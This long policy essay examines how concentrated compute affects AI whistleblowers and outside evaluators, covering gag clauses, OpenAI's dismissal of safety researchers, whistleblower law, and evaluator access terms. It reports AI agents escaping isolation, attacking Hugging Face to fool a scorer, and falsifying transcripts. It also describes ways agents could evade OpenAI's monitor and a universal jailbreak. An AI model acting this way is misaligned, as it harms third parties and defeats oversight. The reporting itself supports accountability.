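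A non-disparagement clause forbids an employee to criticise the company, sometimes for life. These clauses suppress more criticism when there are few employers. An engineer who had signed lifelong clauses at three of five frontier developers could not criticise 60% of them. If there were thirty developers, the same three clauses would cover only 10% of them.

Confidentiality rules have a legitimate purpose, because a rival could copy a model's design. They can also suppress dissent if they are so vague that staff can't tell beforehand what is confidential. Spreading chips among more companies might make these rules stricter, since each company would have more rivals to hide its designs from.

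Most American employers can dismiss someone without giving a reason, and they can search for whoever spoke to the press. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, describes reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT to find leakers. The tool reportedly compared news articles with internal messages and documents to identify employees who had seen the leaked information. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for comment. Almost any company could rent a model to do the same kind of search.

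Concentrated compute matters most when an objector needs another job. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) describes the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, which may make speaking out socially harder. A single public accusation of mishandling secrets could discourage every developer with enough compute for frontier training from hiring the objector.

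### Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. To remain free to speak, he mainly risked losing money rather than access to a computing cluster. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). AIWI says this was 85% of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with about $350,000.

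OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms in May 2024. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. Altman may well be right that OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it didn't need to as long as people signed.

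AIWI repeats an online post's claim that more than 500 former employees had signed the terms and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. The second figure includes only people who announced their release, so the number free to speak was probably far higher. If the first figure is roughly right, hundreds of people accepted terms that became a public scandal once one person refused them.

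In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against people who raise safety concerns, and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked that staff be allowed to go public without punishment if those channels failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate was important.

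Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Far more people signed the 2026 letter on pacing AI development, but signing it was safer because it didn't accuse their employers of silencing people.

Kokotajlo won because the press took up his case and he was prepared to lose the money. He did so without the backing of a rival developer or a court. AIWI thinks the case influenced later laws, but says the direct link is unknown.

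### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had been trying to keep AI models monitorable, which for now mostly means that people can read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Newer designs might reason for longer but write less of it down.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. Over the summer, Balesni argued that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see, and discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on its investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

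On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set the messaging app Signal to delete their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. Korbak had a professional reason to talk to Greenblatt because METR had brought him into the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. A week later the company dismissed all three.

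OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and gives no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

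The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring.

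Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

It isn't clear from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI may have proof but be unable to publish it without revealing the designs it wants to protect, and the researchers have an obvious interest in presenting the dispute as one about safety. But even if OpenAI's account is true, its vagueness is likely to discourage other staff. Employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke can't be sure of following it, so cautious ones will avoid outside assessors altogether.

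Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute. The three dismissed researchers gave a similar warning in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI's research leaders replied that they agreed with the letter that the industry needs a shared commitment to monitorability, so the researchers may have won part of the argument.

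Critics also pointed out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch and two other advocates argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that under voluntary rules a company shares only what it wants to.

Similar disputes had occurred earlier at OpenAI. In April 2024 the company dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't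 tell from these cases how often OpenAI punishes dissent, because even a company that never punished dissent would sometimes dismiss critics for other reasons.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman to ask what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Their letter also described two employees who had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

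The Democrats were in the minority and could not compel Altman to answer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their party won both houses of Congress in November, so from January its committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas.

The concentration of compute limits where the researchers OpenAI dismissed can continue their work, although OpenAI didn't need its control of compute to dismiss them. Independent assessors such as METR, which has since hired Greenblatt, are a partial alternative to working for another large developer. A researcher at METR may be able to study frontier models, but METR needs the developers' consent for internal access, so a researcher whom developers distrusted might still have trouble continuing her work.

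### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Some Google DeepMind staff in Britain have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. The clause drew public attention on 21 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, described it to the BBC. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also left over military work, posted the wording of an agreement he signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for disclosures protected by whistleblowing law, and that nothing had changed after he formally raised this in September.

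Dozens of current staff then discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984". On 30 October a Google executive told them that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November Google said it had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the ban on criticism ends when they leave. Google added, in the statement quoted by NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety.

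New hires at Google DeepMind therefore have a better contract, though they still can't criticise the company while they work there. Existing staff, who have been there longer and so probably know more, have only a promise that another executive could withdraw.

Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any such term to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure, which is a report that meets the conditions of whistleblowing law. The rest of the clause can still stand. Liguori and Kirsch objected to military work that may be lawful, and the opinion that Google shouldn't do it probably isn't a protected disclosure. The clause may also deter people from making reports that the law protects. One employee doubted that it was enforceable but thought it was meant to intimidate.

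Google made its changes within two weeks of the first publicity, so publicity and pressure from staff probably helped, as they had at OpenAI in 2024.

### Why whistleblower law fits AI poorly

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that someone has broken the law. Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers, such as a model that its developer can't reliably control, may not be illegal until they cause harm.

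The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Private-sector laws mostly cover particular offences. State laws mostly require a legal violation, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception. In an example they consider, it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body.

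Employees can be better protected for reporting that their company lied about safety than for reporting the danger itself. If a company misleads investors, staff can report it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if penalties exceed $1 million, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). An employee who reports that a model is dangerous can't claim this reward if the company hasn't misled investors about it.

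AI safety laws partly close this gap, because when a safety measure is compulsory, omitting it is a violation that staff can report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The table compares both regimes with British law and with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress has not passed.

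| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Court injunction and legal fees |
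| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors, trainees, job applicants, shareholders | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The company or a public authority; the public if they fail to act or danger is imminent | Compensation and interim relief; the employer must show that it acted for another reason |
| UK, Employment Rights Act | Workers, including many contractors and agency staff | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, danger to health or safety, environmental damage, cover-ups | The employer or a regulator; the press under stricter conditions | Uncapped compensation; gagging terms void for protected disclosures |
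| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, substantial and specific dangers | Federal government, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

SB 53 is the only one of the four whose protection depends directly on compute. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It protects only staff with safety duties, so an engineer in another department who discovered a danger would not be covered. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

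Sayidali and colleagues also object to SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Their criticism is fair, but they overlook that SB 53 also protects covered employees who report a developer for violating the act itself. A covered employee can report a company for ignoring its own published safety framework without showing that anyone is in danger.

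The EU regime covers the widest range of people. Its protection for reports about the AI Act was due to begin in August 2026, so it has barely been tried. It will probably help people who work in EU countries most, but much of the research at frontier developers takes place in California and London.

British law can protect staff who report a danger to health or safety, even if nothing illegal is involved. But the report must tend to show that the danger is at least likely, and tribunals have read "likely" as more probable than not. A researcher who put the chance of a disaster at 10% might therefore not be protected, even though most people would want to hear from her.

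None of these laws would clearly have protected the three OpenAI researchers. Under SB 53, Balesni might argue that his warnings to a senior executive were protected reports of a catastrophic risk. If he could show that they contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. But METR and Redwood are not public authorities, so SB 53 would not cover conversations with them, and the pending federal bill probably wouldn't either. Staff would need explicit protection for talking to outside assessors, and Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on these conversations.

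Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished by 1 December. If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections.

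The bill offers no financial reward. Beri and Baker propose giving AI whistleblowers a share of the fine, possibly more than the SEC's 30%, because whistleblowers may be giving up very lucrative careers. This would work only if fines were large. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000 for each violation, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked.

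### How many people stay silent

No one has published a good estimate of how often staff at frontier developers see a serious danger and say nothing. AIWI has invited employees of six companies to take an anonymous survey and plans to publish a report. Respondents will be volunteers, who may be more worried than their colleagues or less afraid of being identified.

Counts of known cases are easier to find. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. Six of these involve named people, and the other 16 involve anonymous reports to journalists over about a year. OpenAI accounts for six of the anonymous cases and xAI for five. One xAI case alone involved more than 30 workers, so the number of cases is a poor guide to how many people were involved. The named cases extend well beyond frontier AI and include those of a Tesla employee who reported safety problems and Frances Haugen, who disclosed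 internal Facebook documents.

In all six named cases, the company changed something afterwards. These cases may overstate how often complaints lead to change, because a complaint that achieved nothing is less likely to become well known.

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from public lists of notable cases, dating from 1978 to 2020 and covering 15 industries. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of them, and 43% to 57% suffered damage to their careers. The lower figure in each range counts only the clear cases, and the higher one adds every case in which the facts are unknown.

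At least 43% of the 30 whistleblowers feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. All of them eventually spoke up, so people who stayed silent may have been more afraid or more doubtful. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside. A company that ignores an internal complaint may therefore find that the employee takes it to a journalist or a regulator.

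Cases like these can show how employers punish people and how the punishment affects them, but not how common silence is. The same 30 whistleblowers might have come from 60 people who saw wrongdoing, in which case half stayed silent, or from 3,000, in which case 99% did. It is also uncertain how often people who speak are punished. Punishment helps make a case famous, so the sample may overstate the rate. But people who expected the worst punishment may never have spoken, and their cases would not be on any list.

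Companies could help by publishing how many internal reports they receive and what they do about them. In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only one of the six frontier companies AIWI examined that had published its whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after the dispute over Kokotajlo's agreement. By November 2025, four companies had told a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that they protect people who report concerns in good faith. Those are the companies' own descriptions, and AIWI says many employees don't know about the channels open to them. When AIWI ran a campaign asking employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels, one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

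## Whether outsiders can check, and refuse, those who hold the compute

When staff stay silent, outsiders have to find the problems themselves. These outsiders include evaluators and academics who want to check a developer's claims about its models, and companies that depend on a controller of compute for chips or contracts and may want to refuse its demands. A shortage of compute can weaken both groups, but evaluators most often lack permission to examine the models.

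### What researchers can check with few chips

Researchers don't need many chips to test a model a developer has already released. They can pay for its answers or, if the weights are open, run it themselves and examine how it works. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a single technique for getting past a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert testing.

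OpenAI says it dealt with the problem and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim. AISI probably lacked access rather than chips, since it had needed only six hours to break the version it did test.

Outsiders find it much harder to check how a developer trained a model. In July 2026 METR set out what independent researchers would need to explain why AI agents misbehave. Its list, according to The Decoder, includes the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and software that searches the training data for similar incidents. Ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model differs, would also help.

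Most of that list requires the developer's consent but relatively few chips. Ablation tests require the developer's consent and many chips, because each test means training a model again. A test at just 1% of the scale projected for the frontier in mid-2026 would occupy 8,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The cluster of 300 H100s that Princeton University announced in 2024, which was large for a university, would take more than six years to run the same test and about 130 years to train Grok 4.

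At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using about 4,000 times as much compute as Princeton's cluster provides. The figures for university compute are two years old, but the gap with companies has probably widened since, because OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025. According to Stanford University's AI Index, companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023.

Specialist evaluators can't afford as much compute as frontier developers either. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. At the prices Sastry and colleagues assumed, all of it would rent about a seventh of the compute needed for one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

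Researchers can learn a good deal from smaller models, and a university with 8,000 chips could do far more of this work on its own models. But however many chips it had, it could not check a developer's unreleased model without that model's parameters and training data. Spreading compute more widely would therefore help outsiders repeat experiments and test general claims, but would do much less to show them what happens inside a company.

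### Who decides what evaluators see

Developers decide who may examine their unreleased models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outside evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so Charnock and colleagues propose a common way to describe levels of access.

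OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders considerably more access during 2026, but only on terms the companies agreed to. In each arrangement below, the developer granted the access, and none of the reported terms let the evaluator stop a training run or a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that, at most laboratories, outsiders can only ask, warn or publish.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What the evaluators could see | Who controls publication |
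|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model and its raw written reasoning, through an online interface | OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Evaluators publish a broad summary; OpenAI may redact it, and they may not disclose the redactions |
| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation, July–August | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the agents' messages and nine researchers | Evaluators publish; OpenAI may redact, and they may say whether the redactions matter |
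| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, without model architecture | METR publishes; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Apollo publishes; OpenAI may redact, and Apollo needs its confirmation to use some of what staff say |

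The terms changed considerably within a few months. For the June test, METR (2026) worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before METR published it.

At Anthropic, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models.

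Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what they cover. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open, so evaluators seem to have some bargaining power.

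Anthropic places outside evaluators in three tiers, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

Anthropic withholds the architecture from its evaluators because they may also work for competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when a safety question depends on them. The worry about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

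A model's architecture can affect how much of its reasoning people can read, which worried Korbak and Balesni at OpenAI. An evaluator who doesn't know the architecture may not be able to judge how much of the reasoning is missing from the transcript.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike those supervisors, METR, one of the evaluators, can only publish its findings. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations. That protects METR from one kind of pressure, but METR still needs Anthropic's consent to keep working there.

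Some evidence suggests that this need affects what evaluators write. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader's comment below the report, citing a footnote, adds that companies could leave the process silently at any time and that METR avoided unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments.

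### OpenAI's pilot and the programme that followed

In OpenAI's pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors the company's AI agents. From 21 July to 11 August, the two worked under constant escort, on computers that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. It also reports their finding that agents running in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, might be able to escape security limits and act with all of their users' permissions.

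OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary in October. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. Secrecy was easy to justify before the repairs, since the full report might have told an attacker how to hide an agent's actions. Stopping the evaluators from saying what OpenAI removed is harder to justify, because readers can't tell whether the redactions protect the system or the company's reputation.

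The pilot still tested a monitoring system that outsiders could not have tested by buying access to a model, because the system runs inside OpenAI. The pilot took only two people and three weeks, which suggests that deep access can matter more than a large cluster.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, so assessors may see problems develop before the model is finished. OpenAI chose METR again after METR reported flaws in OpenAI's systems, which is modest evidence that OpenAI does not punish evaluators for critical findings.

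Altman promised in September that evaluators would have access like an employee's. The thezvi post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms don't meet that promise. For example, Apollo's six-person team may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may also redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

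Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

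The rule about conversations matters more because OpenAI had dismissed Korbak the month before. He says it was over how he communicated with METR. The employees an assessor could learn most from are those with worries their managers don't share, and they may not want the company to know that they contacted the assessor.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of what a developer misses and what outsiders can then find out. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had tried to isolate the AI agents from the internet and from each other. But the agents could all download software through a shared service called Artifactory, and they used it to exchange messages and eventually to get out of their isolation.

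Staff had several chances to stop this earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, and an internal team noticed around then. Responders traced a 27 June monitoring alert to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

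On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed Artifactory, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet realize how significant the message board was. By the next day the agents had built another one, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories.

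OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

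Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public warning when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack with its agents on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems led its responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials. By then, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

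Hugging Face could do this because the agents had attacked computers it ran, so it had records that OpenAI did not control. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, outsiders would probably have learned of it only if OpenAI or an employee chose to tell them. The law might not have required OpenAI to disclose it, either. The Next Web points out that European reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI used it only internally.

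An evaluator working inside OpenAI in June might have asked why the evaluation was still running, but would have needed access to the incident team's discussions as well as to the models. Even under the terms agreed since then, the evaluator could not have stopped the evaluation.

### What the outside investigators found

On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced in an update to its first notice about the attack that METR and Redwood were assessing how the models had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

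The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be broken into in the intended way, so agents given those targets looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the secret codes that were supposed to prove success, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a code improperly.

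Some agents also learned to falsify their transcripts by making one command appear while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot. Future investigators may therefore be unable to rely on transcripts alone, even if a developer hands over every one.

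Wijk and colleagues needed a lot of help from OpenAI to establish this. They had expected to spend two days on its premises but spent six. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI later gave them nearly 1,200, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. To test whether the larger set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

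This was a real check on OpenAI's evidence, and it needed few chips. Reading the transcripts took much more compute, because many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI in six days. OpenAI also raised the limits on how fast they could use the model. Without that compute, they could not have done a similar investigation in the same time.

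The agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors and found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying but could not rule it out. Using another company's model would have required OpenAI to let a competitor receive its confidential transcripts. A good enough open-weight model running on the investigators' own chips could have avoided both problems, so wider access to compute would have made the investigation more independent in this respect.

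OpenAI also set the investigation's scope. It chose the dates and agreed to seven questions about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and how training had produced the behaviour. From METR's list of requirements, the investigators got the transcripts and interviews, but they could not run the model responsible for most of the attack or have its training data searched. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run the model either.

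OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, and the investigators say they noted any other omission important to their conclusions. Because they could comment on redactions, their account is more trustworthy than a summary with undisclosed cuts.

As a result, outsiders have good independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but much less of how OpenAI behaved. The account of the missed warnings comes mainly from the company itself. It is unflattering enough to be credible, but nobody independent has checked whether it is complete.

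An evaluator who wants a company's records has to ask the company, but a litigant can ask a judge to order the company to hand them over. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That figure is an allegation, and OpenAI has not lost the case.

### A landlord that is also a rival

Companies that rent compute face a more direct threat than evaluators do, because whoever controls that compute can take away something they already use. Anthropic, for example, leases Colossus 1 from its rival SpaceX, and Musk has claimed that SpaceX has the right to "reclaim the compute".

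The press release about the lease does not mention such a right. The contract could still include it, because companies seldom publish all the terms of a lease, but Musk's remark alone doesn't prove that it does. Such a right would give SpaceX much more power if SpaceX alone could decide when it applies than if it had to convince a court or an arbitrator.

Reports also differ on how long the lease lasts. If it lasts several years, SpaceX's right to reclaim the chips would be Anthropic's main vulnerability. SpaceX would hardly need that right under a short lease, because it could wait a few months and refuse to renew.

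Musk's claim is evidence of a capacity to retaliate, but it doesn't show that anyone has retaliated. The capacity alone could influence Anthropic, because a company that might lose a data centre has a reason to avoid offending the data centre's owner. If the company stays quiet for that reason, outsiders will have no incident to observe.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

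On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The designation is meant to exclude suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. The department argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might restrict its product during an operation. A company that rents computing power might have much the same worry about its provider.

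Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so enforcing this literally would have cut Anthropic off from most of its compute. The formal designation in March was narrower. Anthropic said it applied only to the use of Claude in work on the department's contracts, and the three cloud companies continued to offer Claude to their other customers.

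Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Anthropic was likely to show the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for publicly criticising the department's position. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, which was considering the designation under the other statute, refused to suspend it while the case continued. Both rulings concerned temporary relief and did not finally decide whether the government had acted lawfully.

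After Anthropic's refusal, the government punished it by withdrawing business and imposing a damaging designation. Judge Lin's ruling is strong but provisional evidence that this was illegal retaliation. The government acted as a customer and a regulator, and it could have done the same to a developer that owned all its chips. Concentrated compute did matter to Hegseth's broader threat, because a ban covering three cloud companies would have affected most of Anthropic's hardware.

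Anthropic was able to refuse partly because the contract was small compared with its commercial revenue. The department could do without Anthropic, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with it within about a day. Having several developers therefore protected the government's access to AI and made it easier to punish the one that refused.

### What competing suppliers change

An AI developer that rents compute from several providers can survive losing one of them. By Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle held roughly two-fifths of the compute that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Losing the campus would have harmed Anthropic severely but not fatally. If Anthropic's compute was quadrupling each year, as OpenAI's had been, the loss would have set it back by four to five months.

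That estimate assumes Anthropic could have kept buying at the same rate. Other suppliers are an alternative only if they have spare chips in large enough connected clusters. Anthropic would also have had to adapt its software, because code written for Amazon's chips won't run unchanged on Google's TPUs or Nvidia's processors. A developer that already uses all three, as Anthropic does, can switch more easily than one that has to start from nothing.

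A compute provider's threat to cut off a customer also has to be believable. If it cuts off a large customer, it loses revenue until it finds a replacement, and its other customers may worry about their own contracts. When chips are scarce, the provider loses less revenue because it can replace the customer quickly. SpaceX would not need a replacement, since it could use Colossus 1 to train its own models.

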